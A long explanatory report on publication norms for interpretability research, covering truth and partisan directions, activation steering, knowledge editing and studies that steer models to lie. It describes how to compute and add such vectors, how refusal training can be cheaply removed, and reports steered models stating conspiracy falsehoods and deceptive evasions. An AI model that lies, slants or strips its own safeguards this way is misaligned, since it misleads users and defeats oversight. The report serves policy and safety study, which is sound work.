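# Publication norms for interpretability tools that can make AI models dishonest or politically biased

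## Open models, interpretability tools and the question of disclosure

A publication norm is a shared expectation among researchers about what to release, when and to whom, whether or not a law backs it. Biologists who study dangerous pathogens and people who search software for security flaws have such norms. Questions about release also arise in interpretability, the field that studies what a neural network has learned and how it produces its output. Interpretability researchers have found places inside language models that represent whether a statement is true, or which political party a text sounds like. Their methods can often alter these representations, so a person with a copy of a model may be able to make it assert falsehoods or favour one side in politics. Interpretability is therefore dual-use research, meaning work done for good ends whose results could also do harm.

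A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it, change it and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these open-weight models. It estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because developers cannot recall weights after release and users can remove the models' safeguards with relative ease.

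### Weights, activations, directions and probes

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. They change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed. The model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces one list of numbers for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Each list is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some concept varies.

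Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a line for truth. They assembled short sentences whose truth nobody disputes, about which country a city lies in, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means. They ran the sentences through Llama 2, an earlier family of Meta models, and recorded the activations at the punctuation mark that closes each sentence, where a preliminary test had suggested that the model stores information about the sentence as a whole. Then they averaged the activations of the true sentences (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and took the difference:

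v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose a model had only two activations per sentence. If true sentences averaged (5, 2) and false ones (1, 2), the direction would be the difference, v = (4, 0). The first activation's average differs between true and false sentences. The second, which might track sentence length, has the same average for both, so it drops out.

A direction becomes a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in activations, when someone uses it to sort new sentences. The probe subtracts the overall average from a sentence's activations, multiplies each remaining number by the matching number in v, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. In the toy model the overall average is (3, 2). Subtracting it from a new sentence's activations of (4.5, 2) leaves (1.5, 0). The sum is then 1.5 × 4 = 6, which converts to more than 0.99, so the probe classes the sentence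 as true.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of probes. A probe finds only concepts for which somebody has already prepared labelled examples, and it detects correlation, so the activations it reads may play no part in producing the output. A probe can also learn the wrong concept. Because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, a probe trained on sentences about cities might learn to detect association and then class the false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. Marks and Tegmark countered this by adding negated sentences to the training set. They could not distinguish truth from similar concepts such as "commonly believed", because all their sentences were simple and uncontroversial.

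The difference between two averages is not always the best detector. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) applied the method to politics, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. At the layer she chose for her experiments, the difference between the Republican and Democratic averages reached an AUC of 0.715, which is the chance of ranking a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one (guessing would give 0.5). A probe that learned its direction by a standard statistical fit reached 0.945. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship along more than one dimension.

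### Steering and knowledge editing

An interpretability tool, in the sense that matters here, is a method for reading or for changing what a model represents internally. Changes come in two main kinds. Steering leaves the weights alone and alters the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the activations at some layer, v is the direction and a is the strength. A positive a pushes the text towards the concept, and a negative a pushes it away. In the toy model, adding v once to the average false sentence gives (1, 2) + (4, 0) = (5, 2), which is the average true sentence. Marks and Tegmark scaled their direction on the same principle. To delete a concept without reversing it, a researcher subtracts only the part of h that lies along v. This operation is called ablation, and its formula is h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1.

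Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that a model's output can be steered with one pair of prompts and no training. They ran the words "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the result during later runs. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

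Researchers do not agree on why so crude an operation works. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes how probable the model takes a concept to be before it has read any evidence. Write c for the concept, c′ for its absence and x for the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

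Examples in the prompt change the evidence term, while steering shifts the prior in proportion to the steering strength, a. The two effects add up. Because probability follows an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise, behaviour can change little at first and then switch over a narrow range of strengths. The account's predictions of unseen behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.98 with the results over five tasks. Those tasks mostly concerned personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, so extending the account to factual truth is a plausible guess. If it does extend, prompts and steering vectors are partial substitutes, and publishing a vector adds less to what a misuser can already do.

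Knowledge editing changes a model's weights. It aims to rewrite one stored fact, so that the model places the Louvre in Rome, for instance, without changing anything else it knows. Sharkey and colleagues describe ROME, the best-known technique, as initial progress and cite later work that exposed flaws in it. Anyone who downloads an edited model gets the false fact without running anything extra. Steering usually requires whoever runs the model to add the vector each time, though Turner and colleagues liken the vector to a bias term, an ordinary kind of weight, and a determined person could store the shift permanently. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that editing can insert misinformation as readily as it corrects errors, and that steering can also be used for good or harm.

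### One direction for detecting and inducing

The vector v that helps a developer catch a model lying can also be used to make the model endorse falsehoods. To detect lies, the developer uses a probe based on v to read the activations that the model's sentence produces. If the model asserts a sentence that the probe classifies as false, the developer has reason to suspect a lie. Someone who wants the model to endorse a falsehood can add v to the activations of a false sentence, which moves them to where those of true sentences lie. The later layers compute from these altered activations, and the model labels the sentence true, as it did in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Subtracting v from the activations of a true sentence makes the model reject it.

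Good scientific practice ties detection and steering even more closely together. Because a probe shows only correlation, Sharkey and colleagues advise researchers to treat its result as a hypothesis and test it further, for instance by intervening on the activations. A careful paper on detecting falsehood will therefore often demonstrate how to induce it. If researchers left out the demonstration to follow a publication norm, they would also weaken the evidence that the detector works. Some methods combine the two steps. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) presents one procedure that both detects concepts and steers models towards them, including towards hallucinated responses.

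A probe that classifies sentences well may still be poor at changing a model's answers. Marks and Tegmark found that several kinds of probe sorted true and false sentences about equally well, but the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups usually changed its answers much more than the other probes did. Withholding this more effective probe would protect little, since anyone with the labelled sentences and an open-weight model can compute the averages.

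### Honesty, accuracy, neutrality and refusal

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's honesty, or whether it states what it represents as true, separately from its accuracy, or whether it is right. The test asks a model a factual question several times in a neutral way and treats a consistent answer as its belief. It then puts the model under pressure, for example by asking for a press statement that would read better with a different figure, and records what the model states. The model lies if its statement differs from its belief and is meant to convince a reader. It is inaccurate if its belief differs from the facts. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. A model that believes the rate was 4 per cent and says so is honest but inaccurate, while a model that believes the correct figure but writes "4 per cent" in a press statement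 is lying.

Under this definition, a successful knowledge edit changes B itself, so the edited model repeats the false fact consistently, passes the honesty test and fails the accuracy test. Steering along a truth direction is harder to classify, because it may disturb the model's internal representations as well as its output. Marks and Tegmark studied the truth of statements and set deception aside, so the direction they found tracks truth and only indirectly honesty. Readers of the output get a falsehood in every case, but a developer who screens only for lies could miss an edited model.

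Neutrality means not favouring one side of a contested political question, and there is no agreed measure of it. Ren and colleagues left out questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, because their method needs a fact to check against. A model can also be honest and accurate but still slanted. For example, it might answer a question about raising the minimum wage by correctly describing the drawbacks and leaving out the benefits. Tam's partisan direction is whatever separates Republican from Democratic members' tweets, so its midpoint lies between two American parties at one point in time. Removing the direction did not guarantee neutral text. Tam suggests that some slant may be spread through the weights, lie along other dimensions, or re-emerge in later layers.

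Refusal removal means altering an open-weight model so that it no longer declines requests it classes as harmful. It has been studied far more than altering models to induce falsehood or slant. Sharkey and colleagues describe a "refusal direction" that other researchers found in chat models, and evidence that people can cheaply undo refusal training by intervening on activations or by fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples. The models' refusals therefore have low tamper resistance, the degree to which trained behaviour survives deliberate changes to weights or activations. These findings shouldn't be assumed to apply to honesty or neutrality without separate tests. Refusal removal also tends to harm different people. Someone who uses a model without refusals generally knows what it is and wants its help, so any harm falls on third parties, whereas a model altered to mislead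 is likely to harm its own users, who may not know that it has been changed.

### What a norm could regulate

Release is not a yes-or-no choice. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, made the point about machine-generated images, audio and text, and separated what researchers release from when they release it and to whom. They also distinguished three hazards. An attention hazard alerts people who had not thought of a misuse. A data hazard helps people with some technical skill, and a product hazard helps anyone at all. For interpretability tools a publication divides usefully into four parts:

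| Part | Example for a truth direction | What remains for a misuser to do | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Llama 2 represents truth along a line | Work out a method and build it | Attention |
| Method in detail | Which sentences, which layer, what strength | Write and run the code | Data |
| Code | A program that computes v and adds it | Get the model, run the program | Data |
| Finished artefact | The computed v, or an altered model | Download it | Product |

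Disclosure practices already vary. Marks and Tegmark released their code and data. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026), a study of the side effects of steering, promises all the code needed to replicate its results but withholds the specific intervention parameters that could weaken deployed models' safeguards. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the concepts that one neuron can respond to, includes only a risk statement, which says that steering could manipulate outputs but that ordinary responsible-use practice is enough.

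With steering, the four parts are closely linked. If a vector is the difference of two averages, a reader who knows the method can easily compute it, so withholding the vector offers little protection. Much of the work may be in settling the details. Tam reports that the complete procedure took more than 50 hours of graphics-processor time, and that settling on it took more than 1,000. A sentence naming the right layer could help an imitator more than the program would. *The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models withstand attempts to get round their safeguards, draws a distinction that is useful for all four parts, between releases that merely document a weakness and those that materially cut the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. A publication's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing means already allow.

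Norms from other fields offer several responses. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or a deadline. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends 60 to 90 days' notice for attacks on language technology. For open-weight models, it asks for best-effort alerts to the developer or hosting platform, though neither can patch copies already downloaded. It treats releasing code as a separate decision. Staged release means publishing in steps, with the riskier parts released later or to fewer people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a staged scheme ranging from full publication, through access for vetted researchers, to delayed release, where the authors immediately announce what they are withholding and why. Barez and colleagues urge care over what researchers publish but do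 not ask for restrictions on interpretability research itself.

The question is whether any of the four parts warrants advance notice, delay, restriction or only a statement of risk, given that nobody can withdraw the models concerned. The answer depends on how strongly these tools change what a model asserts, and how much work a publication saves someone who could get a similar result with a prompt or by fine-tuning. It also depends on whether altered models reach people and change their minds, and whether a delay would give anyone time to do something useful.

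## Theory of when publishing helps attackers more than defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that could write plausible prose, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their copy to show that a malicious actor could replicate it too. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model for writing fake news, and released its code, arguing that defenders need to know the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that lessons from software flaws apply to AI research, and set out in general terms when publishing reduces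 or increases misuse.

Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the benefits of publishing for economic growth, scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### What each side gains

Publishing does not help attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a condition Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might make the discovery themselves or learn of it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the possibility that another research group would soon publish the same result, because if every group published on that basis, the whole field would publish everything. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", a question that suits a publication norm because a norm applies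 to everyone.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow research at all, how much work they would still have to do, and how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into an attack. Defences that use directions in a model's activations are very easy to turn into attacks. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch that uses a direction to restore safeguards in fine-tuned open-weight models, and warns that reversing the patch's sign weakens refusal. It therefore treats the direction vectors as controlled artefacts and prefers staged disclosure, but does not claim that this eliminates misuse.

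A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply its findings but could not have discovered them, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps people who are nearly expert. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. A ready-made steering vector mostly helps people who cannot write a short program, and an altered model helps people with no technical skill.

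AI agents may be adding to the number of actors who need no help. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how laboratories should release powerful models, argues that agents can cheaply and independently find the same software vulnerability for many actors. If agents can also rebuild an interpretability method from its written description, then withholding the code protects less than it would have in 2020.

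A publication may help defenders by alerting them to a threat or by helping them find a remedy. An alert is redundant when the misuse is obvious, and it is easy to see that somebody might want a politically slanted model. Most of the defensive value of an interpretability paper must therefore come from what defenders learn about recognising or repairing such a model. That value depends on how many people start work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can be spread.

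*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that AI security research still rewards attack papers too strongly, even in areas where researchers already know the threats and now need to mitigate them. It grants that some subfields may reasonably concentrate on attacks because they do not yet understand what they are defending against. Defensive work can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software vulnerabilities may benefit both sides, and treats how to tilt the balance towards safety as an open question.

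### Why software security is a weak guide

Several conditions make it reasonable to publish a software flaw after warning its maker. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Early access to an AI model can serve the same purpose as a warning. *The Oracle's Gambit* recounts that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

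Other fields have no equivalent of a software patch. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe add that in the 1960s, a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge would have helped a country build a nuclear bomb but not a better bomb shelter.

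Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the master key, because it exploits social habits. Criminals once imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone to trick an employee into sending money, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Warning everyone to be suspicious may also lead people to distrust true information. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and do not measure that fraction.

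Attackers who alter a model to mislead people exploit trust in fluent answers and the free circulation of weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers do not, by default, see how people use the weights they have released. Platforms that run open models for customers know which models they serve, so a developer could work with them on monitoring. Defenders could also spread a remedy quickly through these platforms, though it would not reach copies on private computers.

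Detection is the most plausible remedy, but Shevlane and Dafoe see two problems with it. First, attackers can adapt to a detector. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their own detection system, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the system was trained on many of them. Second, a working detector may be impractical to deploy. For example, a detector of fake voices would be impractical if it required surveillance of phone calls.

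Both difficulties apply to interpretability. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found distinct activation signatures for hallucination and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and proposed "watchdog" classifiers based on them. Someone altering a model could run the same classifier and adjust the alteration until the model passes. The classifier also needs the model's activations, which are available to a hosting platform or a researcher who downloads the model. People who use the model through someone else's website see only text, so they depend on others to check.

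### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its categories partly match those that Ovadya and Whittlestone later used for synthetic media, but they also include the idea hazard, in which a general idea is enough to create the risk because a capable developer can work out the details. The knowledge that a fission reaction could power a bomb was an idea hazard, and the finding that a model represents truth along a line is a much milder one.

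Information that is already public can still be hazardous, because an adversary has to search among many ways to do harm, and experts who keep discussing one promising method shorten that search. This weakens the common defence that a paper only repeats what people know. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Staged publication schemes could have the same problem if authors immediately announce what they are withholding and why. A routine notice on every paper of a certain type would reveal less than one that singles out a dangerous result.

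Bostrom lists hazards but does not estimate how common or serious they are. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information often outweigh its harms. Where the danger comes from partial information, he suggests providing more. That may apply to people who use a downloaded model without knowing how easily someone could have changed it.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework for judging the marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model, measured against closed models and older technologies such as web search. Their framework concerns models, but it adapts to a paper on steering a model's politics:

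| Step | What an assessor of the steering paper would establish |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who wants a slanted model, with what resources, and how it would reach readers |
| Existing risk | What the same people can do with prompts, fine-tuning or human writers |
| Existing defences | Whether platforms, auditors or readers notice slanted models now |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Whether the method produces more slant, or subtler slant, for less work |
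| Ease of new defences | Whether the paper enables a better detector that people would use |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | For example, that detectors keep pace with new models |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but fine-tuned open models let people with no expertise make them, and the images had harmed real victims. Kapoor and colleagues made the software judgement in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos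 Preview has since completed a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish, so assessors need to repeat such judgements as models improve.

The image case is more relevant to altered language models. Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying image models, but feasible and justified to crack down on the distribution of versions tailored for abuse. By analogy, a rule against distributing covertly slanted models is more likely to work than a rule against describing how to make one. The analogy is imperfect because a platform can recognise an abusive image model by what it produces, whereas a slanted language model may look ordinary.

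Experts accept the principle of marginal risk more widely than they apply it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness, but Kapoor and colleagues had found the marginal-risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The marginal-risk framework also has acknowledged limits, since it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot anticipate unknown kinds of misuse.

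### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 actors want to release a slanted model and 80 of them can already make one. Defenders detect 30 per cent of the slanted models, which leaves 56 undetected. A new paper then helps both sides, and the number of actors who can make a slanted model rises to 90. If detection stayed at 30 per cent, 63 models would go undetected. The paper reduces the number of undetected models only if defenders catch more than 34 of the 90, or about 38 per cent.

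In general, let m₀ and m₁ be the number of makers before and after publication, and d₀ and d₁ the share that defenders detect. Publication helps if

d₁ > 1 − (m₀ / m₁)(1 − d₀)

The ratio m₀ / m₁ expresses marginal risk. The nearer it is to 1, the less defenders must improve. With detection starting at 30 per cent each time:

| Invented case | Makers before | Makers after | Detection needed (per cent) |
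|---|---|---|---|
| Most actors could already do it | 80 | 90 | 38 |
| Few actors could already do it | 20 | 30 | 53 |
| The paper hardly helps makers | 80 | 82 | 32 |

The two frameworks also disagree about the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues include everything already available. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, along with the argument that someone else will publish. Under the formula, ten papers that each add one maker would each require less than one percentage point of extra detection and would look harmless individually, but together they would require eight. Still, no norm can withdraw papers that are already public. A sensible compromise is to take the existing literature as the baseline and judge a planned line of research as a whole. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* shows similar caution by withholding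 settings even though the steering methods it studies were already public.

The example leaves out severity. If the aim is to keep the number of readers of undetected models from rising, the required detection rate depends on how many readers each newcomer's model reaches. It would rise from 38 to 69 per cent if each reached ten times as many as an existing maker's model, and fall to just over 30 per cent if each reached a hundredth as many. The example also holds the number of interested actors at 100, although publicity might raise it, and treats detected models as harmless, although copies may keep circulating.

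The timing of improvements in detection also matters. Suppose detection stays at 30 per cent for a year after publication and then rises to 45 per cent. There are seven more undetected models than before publication during the first year, and 6.5 fewer afterwards (on average), so publication takes a little over two years to make up for its early harm. If the researchers instead tell defenders first, and detection reaches 45 per cent before publication, the number of undetected models falls from 56 to 44, then rises to 49.5 when the paper comes out.

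On those numbers, never publishing would be better, assuming a private group of defenders can match what a whole field would achieve. If the private group detected only 35 per cent of the models, 52 would go undetected, more than the 49.5 under publication. The case for or against secrecy therefore depends largely on whether detectors improve faster in public.

### The debate over publishing interpretability research

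Interpretability researchers argued over publication in 2023 because some feared a different danger, that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported the field but did not think all its work should stay open indefinitely. He guessed that researchers were not yet close to insights that would significantly advance AI, and that closing the field would hinder its growth. But he expected that if they succeeded, they would find such insights before they made AI safe, and would have to make their work private before then. He favoured a network of people across organisations who would share their findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance AI capabilities.

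Under a related proposal, differential publishing, authors first show riskier work, such as findings that could greatly speed up AI, to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They can also choose a step between a private document and a conference paper, such as a post on a specialist forum. Supporters stressed that nobody can take back a publication. They also argued that a few important findings carry most of the risk and benefit, so a run of harmless papers is little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

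Critics answered that far more people work on making AI powerful than on understanding it, so attracting researchers to interpretability matters more than preventing an occasional finding from helping to make AI more powerful. Some thought that what researchers studied mattered more than where they published it, and that work too dangerous to publish was usually not worth doing. There was little evidence that interpretability research had made AI more powerful. The designers of H3, a language-model architecture from 2022, credited it as an inspiration, but participants in the debate knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had lasted in leading models.

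One reply to Soares is relevant to whether detectors improve faster in public. It argues that if a single great insight will solve interpretability, secrecy does little harm, because a small group can find it in private. Secrecy does much more harm if progress comes from tools, which improve through thousands of small corrections by their users, as cars and software libraries did. The commenter would accept AI that was six months more advanced if everyone could look inside their models in return.

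Only some of these arguments apply to induced dishonesty or political slant. The argument about tools applies, perhaps more strongly, because a detector of altered models needs testing on many models and many kinds of alteration. The argument that publication is irreversible also applies. The reassurance that interpretability is still too immature to be dangerous does not apply, because people can steer a model with crude methods and without understanding it deeply. The comparison of numbers does not apply either, because nobody has counted how many people want to slant models and how many are trying to catch them.

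The ranking of risky topics changes too. In the capabilities debate, probing looked fairly safe and fundamental discoveries about how networks compute looked dangerous. For dishonesty, a truth probe is more directly useful for causing harm because it can supply the direction for steering a model to lie, while a fundamental discovery may give a propagandist nothing usable. The advice to avoid research that is too dangerous to publish is also harder to follow, since abandoning work on truth directions would mean losing a way to catch models that lie.

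The trusted few would also be different people. Authors trying to slow down AI capabilities would keep findings from researchers at AI companies. If they were trying to slow down covert slanting instead, they would share findings with some of those researchers, as well as with hosting platforms and model auditors, all of whom would promise not to release altered models. Restricting findings to a trusted group would be most useful for specific artefacts. It could do little to contain an idea that a competent programmer can reconstruct from one sentence.

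### The costs of secrecy

Withholding details makes results harder to check. Suppose a paper reports that adding a vector makes a model more partisan but omits the layer and strength. Other researchers cannot easily tell whether the vector represents partisanship or simply damages the model in a way that looks partisan on one test. A defender who relies on the paper may build a detector for the wrong thing. Giving the details to a few reviewers would reduce this risk, but they would try far fewer models and prompts than the whole field would if the details were public.

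Secrecy also slows some defenders more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and could probably discover a relevant insight themselves. A small hosting platform or a newspaper investigating a chatbot before an election could not, and neither is an obvious candidate for a trusted circle, so they may have only the public literature to rely on.

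Restricting access to interpretability tools gives power to the people who still have them. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders who owe their position to the secrets they can see. This matters especially for political slant, because an AI developer may slant its own model. If only developers and their chosen partners had good tools for finding a political direction, outsiders would struggle to check a developer's assurance that its model was even-handed. Kapoor and colleagues count outside scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, but outsiders need methods as well as models to carry it out.

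Bostrom describes another harm of withholding information, one that a count of undetected models would not include. Norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception makes the next one easier. A researcher who is allowed to leave out dangerous settings can also leave out embarrassing ones and claim they are dangerous, unless someone else has seen both.

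## Laboratory experiments that make models state falsehoods

A method for making models state falsehoods helps attackers only if it works, and a wrong answer is weak evidence that it does. A model whose activations have been altered may answer wrongly because it is lying, mistaken or broken by the change. The main methods for steering models by altering their activations date from 2023. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which steers a model towards truthful answers. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which finds directions for concepts such as honesty, morality and power-seeking and uses them to detect those concepts and to steer the model. Both groups were interested in making models honest, but their methods can also make models less honest.

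### Lies, errors and broken text

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, distinguish lying from hallucination, which is a wrong answer from a model that has no reason to mislead. For simple questions whose answers the model knows, they define

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

Lying intent means the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a goal that lying would serve, such as selling a product. The second formula counts every wrong answer, even gibberish, as a lie. So for some experiments the researchers used a graded score that gave 9 points to a convincing lie, 6 to a less convincing one and 3 to gibberish.

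Neither formula covers a model that receives an ordinary question and a steering vector. To show that the vector induced a lie, an experimenter needs to establish that the model answers correctly without it, states a specific and plausible falsehood with it, and still represents the correct answer while doing so. Other outcomes can look similar:

| Outcome | What the model writes | What it represents as true |
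|---|---|---|
| Lie | A plausible falsehood, meant to convince | The correct answer |
| Implanted error | The same falsehood | The falsehood |
| Role-play | A falsehood in a character's voice | Possibly the correct answer |
| Breakdown | Repetition, stray words or off-topic text | Unclear |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to do so with two copies of GPT-2. One learned to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, in which case it gave a wrong answer. The other learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured how much of each model's activity fell outside its eight strongest patterns:

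RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ values are the sizes of the independent patterns in the activations, from largest to smallest. Residual rank, the measure based on these values, was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher in the copy that had also learned the truth, although both copies gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma interprets the difference as a conflict between what the model has learned and what it writes. However, only one copy's prompts contained the trigger word, which may account for some of the difference. In a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), honest mistakes also raised residual rank, so without an honest answer to the same question for comparison, a high value could mean uncertainty.

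### Steering towards dishonesty

The procedure that Beaglehole and colleagues use for both detection and steering needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. It trains a classifier, f, on the activations those prompts produce at one layer, and then finds the directions in which a small change to the activations most affects the classifier's verdict. These come from the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

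where xᵢ is the list of activations for prompt i and ∇f is the gradient, which shows how f responds to a small change in each activation. The procedure retrains the classifier with more weight on the influential directions, repeats these steps several times, and takes the most influential direction as the concept's vector for that layer.

The method, which reads a model's activations, detected untruthful text well, but only slightly better than asking the model to judge the text. On TruthGen, a set of truthful and untruthful responses, its best versions reached F1 scores of 0.89 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for asking. (F1 combines the share of untruthful texts that are flagged with the share of flagged texts that are untruthful, and 1 is perfect.)

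Beaglehole and colleagues give much less evidence for steering towards falsehood. They show selected examples of dishonest and hallucinated answers, some in Shakespearean English, but do not report how often the steering succeeded. In one example, the steered model considered whether forest fires cause earthquakes and gave a coherent but false answer, with a pseudo-mathematical estimate of the percentage that do. The researchers did have a second model rate the results for another task, in which they steered a model to translate computer code.

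The journal version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the team identified and steered 512 concepts. Finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on a single graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples. The team has published its code.

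The 512 concepts described in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* fall into five classes (fears, experts, moods, places and personas), and they do not measure how easily a model can be made to lie. The falsehoods came from steering models towards a type of speaker. The researchers trained the "conspiracy theorist" concept on 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. Steering with it produced claims that a satellite image of the Earth was the product of a NASA plot to hide that the planet is flat, and that the COVID vaccine was poisonous. These answers are specific enough to mislead someone who does not know about the steering, but they are closer to role-play than to lying.

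Huan and colleagues measured how steering changed the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B lied. They built a lying direction from 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the truth and the other for a lie. When the prompt told the model to lie, it still answered honestly 20 per cent of the time. Steering towards lying reduced that to zero, while steering the other way raised it to 60 per cent. The vector therefore made the model lie more consistently when it was told to lie, which is a smaller achievement than making it lie in response to an ordinary question. Steering also slightly lowered the model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, from 61 to 57 per cent.

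Some of the deception that Huan and colleagues induced would not show up in a count of wrong answers, because it contained no false statement. They told the model to be a malicious liar and asked its opinion of a slightly burnt, bad-tasting cake. When they steered it towards lies of omission, it wrote, "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?"

Two studies from 2026 tested steering on models that had not been told to lie, and neither produced convincing lies. Nyoma added a deception direction to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters while it answered eight factual questions that it normally got right. The steering succeeded on all eight questions by a loose criterion, that the correct word was missing from the answer, but on none by a strict criterion, that the answer contained a specific, plausible falsehood. For example, the model wrote "Harmony" instead of "Mercury" and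 "Snowfall" instead of "Everest". Under weaker steering, it tended to say that it was not sure. Nyoma concludes that deception in such models can be detected in their activations but not produced by steering. Eight questions and one small model are a narrow basis for that conclusion, since a method that worked 25% of the time would still fail on all eight questions about 10% of the time.

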